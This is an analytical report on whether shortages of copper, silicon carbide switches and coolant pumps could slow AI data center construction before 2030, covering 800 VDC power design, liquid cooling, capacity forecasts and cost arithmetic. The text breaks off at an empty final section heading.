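# Copper, silicon carbide and coolant pumps as limits on AI data center growth before 2030

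## What copper, silicon carbide devices and coolant pumps do in an AI data center

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. Builders measure its size in megawatts because its power determines how many chips it can run and how much cooling it needs. Copper carries electricity around the site. Power semiconductors, some made from silicon carbide, convert it from one voltage to another, and pumps move the liquid that takes the heat away. Electric vehicles and power grids use some of the same supply. Forecasters expect the world's data center capacity to double or nearly triple between 2025 and 2030, and the question is whether a shortage of any of the three inputs could slow that growth.

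Forecasts of AI computing capacity usually start from demand or planned spending and convert it into gigawatts, which assumes that every necessary input will be available. If one is not, it can become the binding constraint, meaning that its shortage limits how much capacity gets built and more of any other input would not help. A site with chips for 100 megawatts but cooling for 80 can run only 80 megawatts of them. The data center energy researcher Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that estimates of past energy consumption now broadly agree, and that the main uncertainty is now which constraint will determine how much of the projected demand is met. Mytton's candidates include chips, sites, grid connections and politics. The International Energy Agency (IEA) adds gas turbines, transformers and copper.

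Several of these are already in short supply. The research firm Gartner (2026) says that power availability now constrains AI capacity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) projects that a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need will last through at least the end of 2027. Copper, silicon carbide or pumps would have to be scarcer than power and memory to become the main limit on data center growth.

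### From the grid connection to the chip

Power reaches a large site as alternating current (AC) at medium voltage, often 34,500 volts. A transformer, essentially coils of copper or aluminum wire around a steel core, steps it down to 415 or 480 volts. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) then converts the current to direct current (DC), which keeps its batteries charged, and back to AC. The batteries keep the computers running when the grid fails. *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the loss in that double conversion at 2–3%. The power then flows into the busway, an enclosed run of metal bars above the rows of computers, with points where each rack can tap in.

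A rack is a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. Inside it, units called power shelves convert the AC to DC at about 50 volts (designs range from 48 to 54). A busbar, which is a solid metal bar usually made of copper, carries this current down the rack to the computing trays. Finally, voltage regulators on the circuit board reduce the 50 volts to less than one. A 2,300-watt chip running below one volt draws more than 2,300 amperes, so designers put the regulators as close to the chip as they can.

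So there is copper at every stage, from the transformer windings to the circuit board, and more of it in the short data cables that link the chips to one another. High-voltage switches sit in two places only, the UPS and the power shelves. (The regulators next to the chip are switches too, but low-voltage ones, and silicon does that job well.)

A switch here is a transistor that turns current on and off many thousands of times a second. This rapid switching lets a small coil or transformer change the voltage, and it can also convert AC to DC. Large UPS units commonly use the insulated-gate bipolar transistor (IGBT), an older silicon device that many companies make but that wastes more energy at high switching speeds. The newer alternative is the silicon carbide (SiC) MOSFET, a fast and efficient switch for high voltages. Silicon carbide withstands a much stronger electric field than silicon,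 so a device for a given voltage can be thinner and lose less power as heat. Faster switching also allows smaller coils, which save scarce rack space.

### Why denser racks need a higher voltage

A few years ago a typical rack drew 5 to 10 kilowatts. Racks built around Vera Rubin, the chip maker Nvidia's current generation, draw 180 to 220, and a coming design called Kyber approaches 660. Nvidia packs the chips closely because the copper cables that link them within a rack work only over short distances, and traffic that leaves the rack travels over a network about eight times slower, according to Bontigui and colleagues. Putting more chips within reach of the copper makes the whole group faster for the same power.

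The trouble is current. Current equals power divided by voltage, I = P/V, so for a rack of 600 kilowatts:

- at 48 volts, 600,000 ÷ 48 = 12,500 amperes
- at 800 volts, 600,000 ÷ 800 = 750 amperes

A conductor loses power as heat, and the loss equals the square of the current times the resistance, I²R. A busbar with a resistance of ten millionths of an ohm would lose about 1,560 watts at 12,500 amperes and less than 6 watts at 750, a ratio of 278 to 1. In practice, engineers would normally use a thinner bar for the lower current. Cutting the cross-section in proportion to the current reduces the copper to about one-seventeenth and raises the resistance seventeenfold, so the loss falls by a factor of about 17 instead of 278. Staying at 48–54 volts would take about 200 kilograms of busbar for a one-megawatt rack, according to Bontigui and colleagues' figures, and at Kyber's power the power shelves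 alone would fill roughly a whole rack, leaving no room for computers.

Outside the rack the gain is much smaller, because the voltage there is already in the hundreds. Carrying 600 kilowatts takes about 835 amperes in each of three conductors as three-phase AC at 415 volts, or 750 amperes in each of two conductors as DC at 800 volts. At the same current density, the DC conductors need around 40% less metal, a useful saving but far less than the factor of seventeen inside the rack.

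The limit at 50 volts is less strict than the arithmetic suggests. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes a line of racks that stay at 54 volts up to 570 kilowatts, or more than 10,000 amperes, by running liquid coolant through the power shelves and busbars. Above that power, Nvidia plans to bring 800 volts into the rack.

The new arrangement, which the industry calls 800 VDC, distributes power to racks as direct current at about 800 volts, in place of AC outside the rack and about 54 volts DC inside it. In the version closest to use, a power rack (or sidecar) next to the computing racks converts the building's AC to 800 VDC. A shelf in the computing rack, or a module on each tray in later designs, then steps it down to about 50 volts. Builders can also convert the power for a whole row or hall. The most ambitious option is a solid-state transformer,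 which would use power electronics to convert medium-voltage grid power directly to the voltage the data center uses, replacing the copper-wound transformer and the rectifier that follows it.

800 VDC replaces some copper with semiconductors. The busbars are smaller, but the site has to convert power up to 800 volts and then down again, and both steps use many high-voltage switches. Huntington and Tu still describe AC as the default and 800 VDC as an additional option, and Bontigui and colleagues expect 800 VDC to serve about 39 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, so a good part of the build-out will not depend on it.

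### Why an 800-volt bus usually calls for 1,200-volt switches

A switch on an 800-volt line has to withstand more than 800 volts. When it cuts off a current quickly, the small stray inductance in the wiring resists the change and adds a voltage spike. According to EEPower, an electronics trade publication, the spike equals the stray inductance times the rate at which the current changes. With 20 billionths of a henry of inductance and a current falling by 10 amperes every billionth of a second (illustrative values, though plausible for a fast switch), the spike is 200 volts, which brings the total across the device to 1,000. Silicon carbide is attractive because it switches fast, but faster switching makes the spike larger. Common voltage ratings jump from 650 or 750 volts to 1,200, so designers use devices rated for 1,200 volts.

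An 800-volt bus can be built without 1,200-volt silicon carbide (SiC) MOSFETs, although Wolfspeed, which makes SiC devices, says they are required. Power Integrations, another chip supplier, agrees that silicon carbide handles the voltage comfortably and that most transistors made from the rival material gallium nitride, rated at 650 to 750 volts, do not. But Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote a specification that splits the 800 volts into two rails, one 400 volts above a grounded midpoint and one 400 below. Circuits that work between one rail and the midpoint can use 650-volt parts. Google's engineers said they chose 400 volts to "leverage the supply chain established by electric vehicles". For converters that serve a row or a hall, where space is less tight, Huntington and Tu list IGBT rectifiers adapted from existing UPS designs as well as silicon carbide ones.

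### From the chip to the outdoor air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a 600-kilowatt rack gives off about 600 kilowatts of heat. Roland Berger's *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026) puts the limit of air cooling at about 200 kilowatts a rack. Above that, air cannot carry the heat away fast enough, and the rack needs liquid cooling at the chip.

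Direct-to-chip liquid cooling removes heat through a cold plate, a metal block clamped onto the processor. The block is usually copper and has fine channels inside. Coolant flows through the channels, warms up, and leaves through a manifold, the set of pipes that serves the trays in a rack. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, which Schulz and Ye wrote for the data center operator Equinix, describes a closed loop that carries the coolant between the racks and a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU contains pumps, filters, sensors and a heat exchanger made of thin plates. Warm coolant flows on one side of the plates and the building's own water on the other, so heat passes between them without the liquids mixing. This separation protects the narrow channels in the cold plates from any contaminants in the building's water.

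The building's water loop then carries the heat to a chiller or, in a suitable climate, to simpler outdoor coolers. Fans or evaporating water release the heat to the air.

Pumps work in at least two places. Those inside the coolant distribution units (CDUs) push coolant to the racks, and those in the building's plant drive the water loop. For the coolant to warm by the same amount, its flow has to rise in proportion to rack power. Chips at these densities overheat quickly when the flow stops, so operators buy more pumping capacity than the load requires. Schulz and Ye describe CDUs with one spare pump each, and buildings with spare CDUs as well.

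### How much capacity forecasters expect by 2030

Published power forecasts differ by more than a factor of two, and much of the difference comes from what each one counts. IT load is the power that the computing hardware draws, and facility load adds cooling and electrical losses. To estimate peak facility load, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT load by about 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that build and run very large data centers) and by 1.4 for most others. In the same ranking, the largest AI site in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about one gigawatt of IT power.

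JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* projects 97 gigawatts of additions between 2025 and 2030, for a total of 200. Roland Berger projects a total of 165 gigawatts for 2030. Newer forecasts are much higher. In June 2026, Gartner expected power demand to rise from 104 gigawatts in 2025 to 290 in 2030. Morgan Stanley forecasts 316 gigawatts of IT load alone, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). At Epoch AI's ratios, that would mean 380 to 440 gigawatts for the facilities. An older scenario relayed by Aigazine, apparently from the consultancy McKinsey, falls in the middle of these forecasts. For the United States, DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) gives a figure of 118 gigawatts, while 451 Research puts grid demand at 134 gigawatts, according to Quartz (2026).

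| Forecast | What it covers | Start | 2030 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roland Berger | World, all data centers | not given | 165 GW | not given |
| JLL | World, all data centers | 103 GW (2025) | 200 GW | 97 GW |
| Aigazine | World, all data centers | 82 GW (2025) | 219 GW | 137 GW |
| Gartner | World, power demand | 104 GW (2025) | 290 GW | 186 GW |
| Morgan Stanley, via EconoTimes | World, IT load only | 136 GW (end of 2026) | 316 GW | 180 GW |
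| 451 Research, via Quartz | United States, grid demand | 62 GW (2025) | 134 GW | 73 GW |

These cannot all be right. The 451 Research figure for one country is four-fifths of Roland Berger's for the world.

Forecasts in terawatt-hours have to be converted to average gigawatts before they can be compared with capacity. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and considers steeper near-term growth less likely because of bottlenecks. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, 950 terawatt-hours is an average of 108 gigawatts. Gartner's forecast for 2030, a little over 1,200 terawatt-hours, averages about 137 gigawatts, less than half of its 290-gigawatt forecast. The gigawatt forecasts evidently measure the power sites could draw, while the energy forecasts measure what they actually use. Builders size copper, switches and pumps for the peak, so capacity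 is the right measure for all three. Forecasts also change quickly. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) expected only 980 terawatt-hours in 2030.

Forecasters disagree about how much of this is due to AI. JLL puts AI at about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025 and perhaps half in 2030. If AI's share of power matches its share of workloads, it would grow from about 26 gigawatts to 100, an increase of about 75. Roland Berger attributes nearly half of the growth to AI, which comes to around 40 gigawatts if its 16% annual growth rate runs from 2025. In Aigazine's scenario, AI grows from 44 gigawatts to 156, an increase of 112. Epoch AI estimated the starting point by counting the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold through 2025 and multiplying their rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result was about 30 gigawatts of facility load,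 closer to JLL's implied figure than to Aigazine's. Together, the forecasts give a range of 40 to 110 gigawatts of new AI capacity by 2030. Anyone claiming that a material will run out has to show a shortage somewhere within that range, or else say that the claim rests on the higher forecasts.

### Cost, delay and a cap

People use the word "shortage" for at least three different outcomes, and the difference decides whether AI computing grows more slowly.

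In the mildest kind of shortage, buyers still get the part but pay more for it. JLL reports that the average cost of building a data center, excluding the computers, rose from $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 to $10.7 million in 2025, while construction boomed. Fitting out the same megawatt for AI can cost another $25 million. A more expensive input reduces capacity only if it makes a worthwhile project no longer worth building, and that depends on the input's share of the total cost.

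Delay is more serious. The lead time, the wait between ordering a part and receiving it, grows until some sites open late. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the newsletter writer currentclimatedp, lists lead times from the IEA's report of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Morgan Stanley has warned that waits for power could leave American cloud companies with processors they have bought but cannot switch on. A late site does not necessarily mean less computing overall, because a part that one builder fails to get may go to another, and a company that expects a long wait can order early.

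A cap, or limit on total capacity, exists when the supply that data centers can obtain, divided by the amount each megawatt needs, is less than the capacity builders want to build. Suppose the world's factories could supply CDUs for 20 gigawatts a year and builders wanted 25. Builders could then add only 20 gigawatts of liquid-cooled capacity a year, whatever they paid, unless factories expanded, designers found a substitute or other buyers gave up some of their supply. For copper, the same calculation uses copper intensity, which is the tonnes of copper used per megawatt within a stated boundary, such as the rack, the building, or the building plus its share of the grid.

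The three outcomes are confused most often in discussions of copper, because of shortfall forecasts. A shortfall forecast is a projection that expected demand for a material will exceed expected supply at an assumed price. For copper, these forecasts usually cover refined copper, which is metal pure enough for electrical use, made from mined ore or scrap. Buyers can't consume more copper than is available, so by the forecast year the price will have risen until some of them used less or switched to another metal, or until more scrap came in. A projected gap of a given size is therefore compatible with any of the three outcomes for data centers, depending on which buyers give up copper.

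When growth is measured only to 2030, a delay can have the same effect as a cap. If 40 gigawatts were due to open during 2030 and every site slipped by a year, capacity at the end of 2030 would be 40 gigawatts lower than planned, even if no projects were canceled.

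## The case that shortages will slow construction

Most people who expect shortages to slow AI construction predict delays rather than a fixed cap. They argue that demand for AI capacity is growing faster than mines and factories can expand, that carmakers and power grids buy the same copper and many of the same switches, and that builders can't redesign quickly around a part they can't get. They also argue that a data center needs all its parts, so one missing part can leave a finished hall idle. If all four claims are true, some of the capacity planned for 2029 and 2030 will open late, even where the chips have arrived and the grid connection works.

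Mining analysts and traders argue the first two premises for copper, and component distributors argue all four for power devices. Cooling firms have reported shortages of CDUs. Nearly all of these sources sell metal, parts or research that becomes more valuable in a shortage, so their numbers need more checking than usual. Their testimony is still evidence, because they see orders and stocks that outsiders don't.

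### Mines take longer to open than data centers

The fullest argument about copper comes from S&P Global, which sells data and advice to mining companies, investors and governments. In *Copper in the Age of AI*, Yergin, Pascual and colleagues put the average time from discovering a deposit to producing copper at 17 years, compared with a few years to build a data center. Much of that time goes to permits, environmental reviews and talks with local communities. Ore grades are also falling, and existing mines will produce less without new investment. Copper affects AI mainly through the electricity supply. They argue that if power is the main constraint on AI, then "the availability of copper could be a constraining factor" on expanding the power supply, as well as on data center equipment. A data center could have all its busbars and still have to wait for a transmission line. However, they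 present a copper constraint only as a possibility, and the large shortfall that S&P Global projects is for 2040.

Saad Rahim, chief economist of the commodity trader Trafigura, told a *Financial Times* conference that AI could add a million tonnes a year to copper demand by 2030, on top of a deficit that Trafigura already expected. He said this was "not something that anyone has actually factored into" many forecasts of supply and demand, according to the trade-press article *AI could add 1 million tonnes to copper demand by 2030*. Trafigura buys and sells copper, so its economist's forecasts can move a market in which it trades. Rahim's remark dates from March 2025 or earlier, and Yergin and colleagues now give AI and data centers their own category, so adding his million tonnes to a forecast like theirs would double-count AI demand.

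A newer argument is that a fall in the copper price could make a later shortage worse. On November 18, 2026, copper settled at $5.66 a pound, or about $12,500 a tonne, a seven-month low only two months after a record high. Ivan Bebek, chief executive of Coppernico Metals, made this argument in MarketWatch's *Copper's plunge could make the AI data-center buildout more painful* (2026). Companies that look for copper or develop new mines need years of outside money before they sell any metal. When the price drops or swings widely, investors hold back and projects stall. Demand keeps growing in the meantime ("the demand from AI did not go away", Bebek said), so the shortage is worse by the time those mines should have opened. Coppernico explores for copper and gold in South America and depends on this kind of investment.

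The mechanism is plausible, but it works too slowly to matter much before 2030. S&P Global puts the average time from discovery to first production at 17 years, so a deposit discovered in 2026 would produce its first copper in about 2043, and losing its funding now would not reduce supply in 2030. Low prices could reduce supply sooner if they delayed mines already under construction or led scrap dealers to collect less. But copper set a record price two months earlier, and the current price doesn't look low enough to do much of either. Bebek also expected the shortage to make data centers more expensive to build, and said only that it could "eventually" become a bottleneck.

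### Factories for power devices and cooling equipment

A factory takes less time to build than a mine, but manufacturers had organized their planning and purchasing for steadier growth, not for orders on this scale. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* describes power equipment and other critical components as "pacing items", whose delivery sets the schedule for the whole site. McKinsey wrote the article for the manufacturers of these components, who are potential clients. At a conference in June 2026, the leaders of Carrier, 3M and BorgWarner described rapid data center growth. They were already investing to meet it, and De Lombaerde (2026), in *Manufacturers Can Barely Keep Up With the Data Center Gold Rush*, expected that they would have to invest more.

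Liu (2026), in *AI drives power semiconductors into at least a two-year shortage*, reported in August that companies in the supply chain expected power semiconductors to stay in short supply for years, with more than one further round of price increases. One reason, according to Fusion Worldwide's *The AI Power Shortage* (2026), is that investors have put their money into the most advanced chips, while the parts that manage power come from older production lines. Fusion cites figures from the research firm TrendForce showing that the ten largest contract chipmakers ran their 8-inch lines at about 80% of capacity in 2025 and about 90% in 2026. Those lines make power management chips, microcontrollers and gate drivers. Gate drivers are small chips that turn high-voltage switches on and off, and a silicon carbide converter can't run without them.

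There is less evidence for cooling, and it is older. In Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*, Capes, an executive at the cooling company LiquidStack, said during the 2025 CDU shortage that supply was already behind demand. Capes had also heard that a large competitor was "announcing one-year lead times on CDUs". LiquidStack sells CDUs too, so it gains if customers think a rival will deliver late.

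### Other buyers and slow redesign

Copper has many buyers besides data centers. The research firm Wood Mackenzie, which sells forecasts to mining and energy companies, expects copper demand from electric vehicles to double by 2035. One of its executives, Charles Cooper, called copper "the strategic bottleneck of the global energy transition". According to Wood Mackenzie's *Copper demand set to surge 24% by 2035*, data centers add to the pressure on supply because copper is less than 0.5% of a project's cost, so builders buy what they need with little regard for its price. A sudden wave of construction could raise the copper price by 15% or more and run down stocks.

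Data center builders hardly notice the price of copper, so in a shortage, manufacturers of cheaper goods should give it up first and data centers should still get theirs. Wood Mackenzie makes a better argument that data centers will make copper scarce for other buyers than that copper will hold data centers back. The danger to AI would come from price-sensitive buyers that data centers rely on, such as a utility that puts off a new power line.

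Data centers compete for silicon carbide mainly with carmakers, which use most of the supply in traction inverters, the devices that turn a battery's direct current into alternating current for the motor. Knowledge Sourcing Intelligence's *The Silent Collision* (2026) argues that investors have missed this because they follow chips and clean energy separately, though both depend on the same limited supply. IBS Electronics' *AI data centers shift to 800 VDC power* describes AI orders adding to existing demand from vehicles and industry. Fusion Worldwide adds that makers of UPS units and battery storage are switching to silicon carbide, so a hyperscaler's battery order for a new site may compete with its own order for rack power equipment. IBS and Fusion both distribute components, and Knowledge Sourcing Intelligence sells market research.

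But Fusion also reports that Infineon, Renesas, onsemi and other chipmakers are giving AI customers and hyperscalers priority for power chips, while other buyers wait longer. If so, competition from other industries threatens the largest AI builders less than total demand suggests. It could still hurt smaller data center companies and the smaller equipment makers that supply the largest builders.

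The third premise, that buyers can't redesign quickly, has some support for each kind of part. Yergin and colleagues think most practical ways to replace copper are already in use. In power electronics, manufacturers must test and approve a replacement part before using it, and Fusion finds that many designs depend on a single supplier for their microcontrollers. Several of those suppliers are also discontinuing older models. McKinsey notes that AI chip designs fix a rack's power density and cooling needs years ahead, which leaves equipment makers less freedom to improvise. Rand Technology, another distributor, reports in *The next constraint in AI infrastructure* that even hyperscalers are accepting price increases on power components, because alternatives are limited and an interruption would cost far more than the parts.

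This premise is weaker for 1,200-volt switches, because some 800-volt designs can use 650-volt parts or silicon IGBTs instead. A company that has committed to one design can't change it in a month, but the industry can do a good deal of redesigning by 2030 if it starts in 2026.

### One missing part

The last premise is the most intuitive. Fusion Worldwide's *What Procurement Teams Should Do About the AI Power Squeeze Right Now* warns unprepared companies of "a three-dollar microcontroller standing between them and a multi-million-dollar deployment". JLL puts the cost of fitting out a megawatt for AI at $25 million, so a 200-kilowatt rack and its share of the equipment cost about $5 million. If we assume, for illustration, that the equipment has a useful life of five years, each idle quarter wastes a twentieth of that cost, or $250,000, not counting lost revenue.

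The same arithmetic gives the buyer an excellent reason to pay $300 for the three-dollar part, or to stock spares. Fusion itself says that a few months of spare stock costs a fraction of a percent of the rack's value. A cheap part can therefore stop an expensive rack only if buyers can't get it by paying more. Fusion Worldwide's *State of the Industry Q2 2026* (2026) says this happens: "Allocation, not price, decides availability." Allocation means that a manufacturer with too little to sell divides its output among customers by its own rules, often favoring large accounts and long contracts, rather than simply taking the highest bid. The case for delay depends heavily on this claim, because a shortage that buyers could end by paying more would raise costs without slowing construction.

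Some data centers are already delayed, but the best recent account gives a cause other than component shortages. According to Tu (2026), in *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC*, Delta Electronics chairman Ping Cheng told investors on October 29, 2026 that American AI projects were running late because they lacked power and technicians trained in high-voltage direct current. Delta makes the power equipment for such sites, so it has a motive to blame something other than its own deliveries, but it would also be among the first to know if switches were holding up its customers' projects.

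### Fusion Worldwide's scenarios

Shortage forecasts rarely include the length of the delay. Fusion Worldwide, an independent distributor that sells many of these components, published three scenarios through 2028 and assigned each a probability.

| Scenario | Probability | Lead times | Effect on AI sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 30–45 weeks for silicon carbide and microcontrollers | Power devices arrive and go into service one to two quarters after the GPUs; open-market prices run 10–15% above normal |
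| Constrained | 20% | More than 52 weeks, with strict allocation | Clusters power up at least six months late |
| Capacity relief | 15% | 20–26 weeks, after new factories open in late 2027 | No delay given; lead times stay above their level before 2024 |

Fusion doesn't explain how it reached the probabilities. It calls the scenarios "modeled" but publishes no model, and its supporting figures are mostly order backlogs. The equipment maker Vertiv had more than $15 billion of orders waiting in early 2026. Eaton, another equipment maker, counted 32 gigawatts of American data centers under construction and a total backlog of 228 gigawatts, about twelve years of work at the 2025 pace. These backlogs are evidence of strong demand, but not of a shortage of any particular part. The 2025 pace works out to about 19 gigawatts a year, or 95 gigawatts over five years. That is more than the 73 gigawatts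 of extra American grid demand that 451 Research forecasts for 2025 to 2030, although Eaton and 451 Research may not count capacity the same way.

The scenarios also overlap. Two quarters is six months, so the worst baseline outcome is as bad as the mildest constrained one. The 10–15% price premium is oddly small, too. If racks worth millions were sitting idle for lack of cheap parts, their owners should be bidding the open-market price up to several times its usual level. Either strict allocation has left almost nothing for sale on the open market, or few racks are waiting for parts.

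If the probabilities are nonetheless right, the average delay is about three months (0.65 × 3 + 0.20 × 6), taking the shortest delay in each scenario and none in the relief case. Builders would add 8 to 22 gigawatts a year if 40 to 110 gigawatts of new AI capacity were spread evenly over five years. A three-month slip would then lower the total at the end of 2030 by 2 to 5.5 gigawatts, and a six-month slip would lower it by 4 to 11 gigawatts, a tenth of the planned growth. The loss would be greater if construction speeds up toward 2030, as most forecasts imply, and smaller at sites that are also waiting for power, because the two delays would overlap.

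Even these figures cover more than silicon carbide. Fusion's list of scarce parts also includes microcontrollers, power management chips, and connectors whose makers face shortages of copper and specialized tooling. Fusion builds the list around the intelligent power distribution unit, which supplies power to the equipment in a rack and measures how much each outlet uses. Many of the densest AI racks take power through shelves and a busbar instead, so it isn't clear how far the list applies to them. Fusion advises buyers to order a year ahead, keep more stock, approve second suppliers and make an independent distributor a permanent part of their plans. The advice is reasonable, but Fusion stands to gain a lot if buyers follow it.

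### Copper, silicon carbide and pumps named together

Few sources, if any, name busbar copper, 1,200-volt silicon carbide devices and specialty pumps together as a restraint on AI data centers. Fusion names silicon carbide and copper-limited connectors but leaves out pumps. Borecraft's *SiC And GaN Suppliers Are The Next AI Rack Bottleneck*, a post on a hardware blog, mentions busbars, coolant distribution units and silicon carbide in one passage, but it calls only the wafers and power devices the binding constraint and gives no evidence that busbars or pumps are in short supply.

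Market research reports often list "restraints" on an industry, so they are a likely source of such a claim. Mordor Intelligence's *Data Center Power* (2025) lists the cost of electrical equipment, carbon rules, shortages of transformers and switchgear, and local opposition to substations. MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Busways Market* mentions copper, but the problem it describes is the effect of price swings on profits. MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center CDU Pumps Market* names the high capital cost of liquid cooling, which limits how many pumps customers buy rather than how many factories can make. Someone may have combined separate lists like these into one claim. A paywalled report, such as Mordor's, which costs at least $4,750, could also make the claim and support it.

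## The case that shortages will raise costs without limiting capacity

These parts cost little compared with the data centers that use them. A company that spends about $40 million on a megawatt of AI capacity won't cancel it because copper has become expensive, so in a shortage it can outbid almost anyone. High prices then increase the supply of scrap and encourage new factories and substitutes. And if builders run short of power or chips first, having more copper and pumps wouldn't let them open any more sites. If all this is right, a shortage would make data centers more expensive without delaying them.

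### What the inputs cost per megawatt

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes PORTS-Pike, a site in Ohio where OpenAI will build 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and Nvidia expects to sell $150–200 billion of equipment with each generation of chips. If the site uses 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt and pays $12,500 a tonne, slightly more than the price at the end of November 2026, the copper for that capacity would cost about $1.6 billion.

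- Copper: 30 × $12,500 = $375,000 per megawatt
- Nvidia equipment: $150–200 billion ÷ 4,250 = $35–47 million per megawatt
- Copper relative to Nvidia equipment: 0.8–1.1%

A doubling of the copper price would therefore cost the builder about as much as a 1% rise in Nvidia's prices.

Nvidia's figure may be high because the company is forecasting its own sales, but other estimates give nearly the same share. The brokerage Bernstein put the cost of a whole AI data center at about $35 billion per gigawatt, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Wood Mackenzie's share is lower, at under 0.5%, perhaps because the firm counts less copper. Its *Data centres, copper and the power paradox* uses about 20 tonnes of copper per megawatt,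 which would cost just under 0.6% of Epoch AI's total.

Copper prices swung widely in the autumn of 2026 but barely changed the cost of a data center. Morningstar's *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026) reports that the price fell by a fifth between its record on September 9 and the end of November. If a megawatt of capacity uses 30 tonnes of copper, that is a difference of about $89,000, or 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per megawatt.

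Builders could pay far more than the record price for copper if the alternative was to wait. If the hardware lasts five years, a six-month delay wastes a tenth of its cost, or $3 million per megawatt on Epoch AI's figure. That equals $100,000 for each of the 30 tonnes of copper used per megawatt, so a builder could pay nine times the market price to avoid the delay and still break even.

The cost of silicon carbide is harder to estimate because suppliers don't publish a price per megawatt, but the size of the market gives a rough idea. In *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the economist Dana Golden puts world sales of silicon carbide power devices at about $2.1 billion in 2024. If builders add 8 to 22 gigawatts of AI capacity a year at $44 million per megawatt, they will spend $350–970 billion a year. The entire 2024 market for silicon carbide power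 devices, including carmakers' parts, equals 0.2–0.6% of that.

The nearest figure for pumps covers liquid cooling as a whole. Epoch AI's breakdown of data center costs uses an estimate from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend that liquid cooling adds 7–10% to the cost of building the facility, or $0.75–1.07 million per megawatt based on JLL's figure of $10.7 million. This premium over air cooling is net of any savings on fans and air handlers, but it also includes pipes, heat exchangers and labor, so pumps alone should cost less.

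At the highest of these figures, doubling all three costs at once would add about $1.7 million per megawatt, or 4%. Builders have already absorbed a much larger increase in the cost of memory and kept building. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed that memory takes about 30% of the large technology companies' capital spending that year, and said that the price of ordinary memory had tripled.

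### Outbidding other buyers

AI companies also compete with other buyers for memory, which is scarce. South Korea's memory exports were worth 42% more per unit in December 2025 than a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Electronics Supply Chain Outlook* (2026). SemiAnalysis projected that smartphone sales might fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, and Dylan Patel expected the freed-up memory to go to AI.

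AI companies are still short of memory because they want so much that even large cuts by other buyers don't free enough. Outbidding works best for a buyer who needs only a small part of what the others use. AI data centers use a small share of the world's copper, and carmakers still use most of the silicon carbide, so data center builders can outbid other buyers for plenty of both. Coolant distribution units (CDUs) have few buyers outside data centers, so a builder who pays more for one usually takes it from another data center, and total capacity rises only when factories make more CDUs.

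High prices lead manufacturers to expand, but slowly. S&P Global reports that chipmakers have begun investing in memory factories, with significant volumes only from 2027. Copper mines take much longer, so before 2030 a good part of the adjustment would have to come from scrap and from buyers who switch to aluminum. CRU, a firm that forecasts metals markets, expects aluminum to gain share in data centers because it is cheaper. But according to The Northern Miner's *The metals AI data centres need most aren't inside them*, Wood Mackenzie thinks the metals' physical properties determine where each is used, with aluminum in overhead lines and copper in substations and underground cables. An aluminum conductor has to be thicker to carry the same current, which is a much bigger problem inside a rack than on a pylon.

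Shortages of smaller electrical parts can end sooner. Hubbell, an American equipment maker, told investors in October 2026 that data centers' purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80% since 2025, and that it expected a shortage of components for electricity meters to be over by the end of the year (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). Meters are much simpler than transformers, though.

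Copper prices show little sign that buyers fear an imminent shortage. November's fall was the largest in a month since 2011, and MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) attributes it to tariff worries, falling technology shares and doubts about demand from AI. Buyers who expected to run out soon would have had a good reason to stock up as the price fell. The fall is therefore decent evidence against a shortage in the next few months, but poor evidence about 2030.

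### Copper and gallium

Some materials can't be bought at any price. Golden describes a hypothetical confrontation between the United States and China in 2027 that closes the Chinese metals market to the West. Prices jump, the American government offers large sums to the big commodity traders, and ships carrying metal change course. Within weeks most metals are available again, but gallium, a soft metal used in some power semiconductors, is not.

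Golden thinks something similar happened with copper in 2025, when American prices rose relative to prices elsewhere and more copper was shipped to the United States. Gallium is different because it is a by-product of refining aluminum ore, and China makes about 99% of the world's low-purity gallium. China banned exports to the United States in December 2024. By May 2025 the price in Rotterdam had risen more than 150%, to $687 a kilogram, while the price inside China fell because producers there had too much. In November 2025 China suspended its restrictions for one year.

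The distinction is sound, but both parts need qualifying. The copper that reached America in 2025 came from other countries, so higher prices moved metal without adding much to the world's supply. Golden puts the average time to open a new American mine at more than 25 years. This shift in supply is enough for AI builders, who need other buyers to give up only a little. The ban made gallium scarce and expensive, but a quoted price in Rotterdam means that someone outside China was still selling it.

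Silicon carbide contains no gallium. Manufacturers make it from silica sand and petroleum coke, and although China produces over 60% of the powder, American companies are stronger in the next step, growing the crystals. Gallium goes into gallium nitride switches, which handle lower voltages, including the 48-volt distribution inside racks. Golden notes that silicon carbide could replace these switches if necessary. A new gallium ban would then increase demand for silicon carbide just as AI racks were starting to need it. Designs that split the 800 volts to avoid silicon carbide would also lose gallium nitride as an option for their 650-volt parts, though they could still use silicon.

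### What builders run short of first

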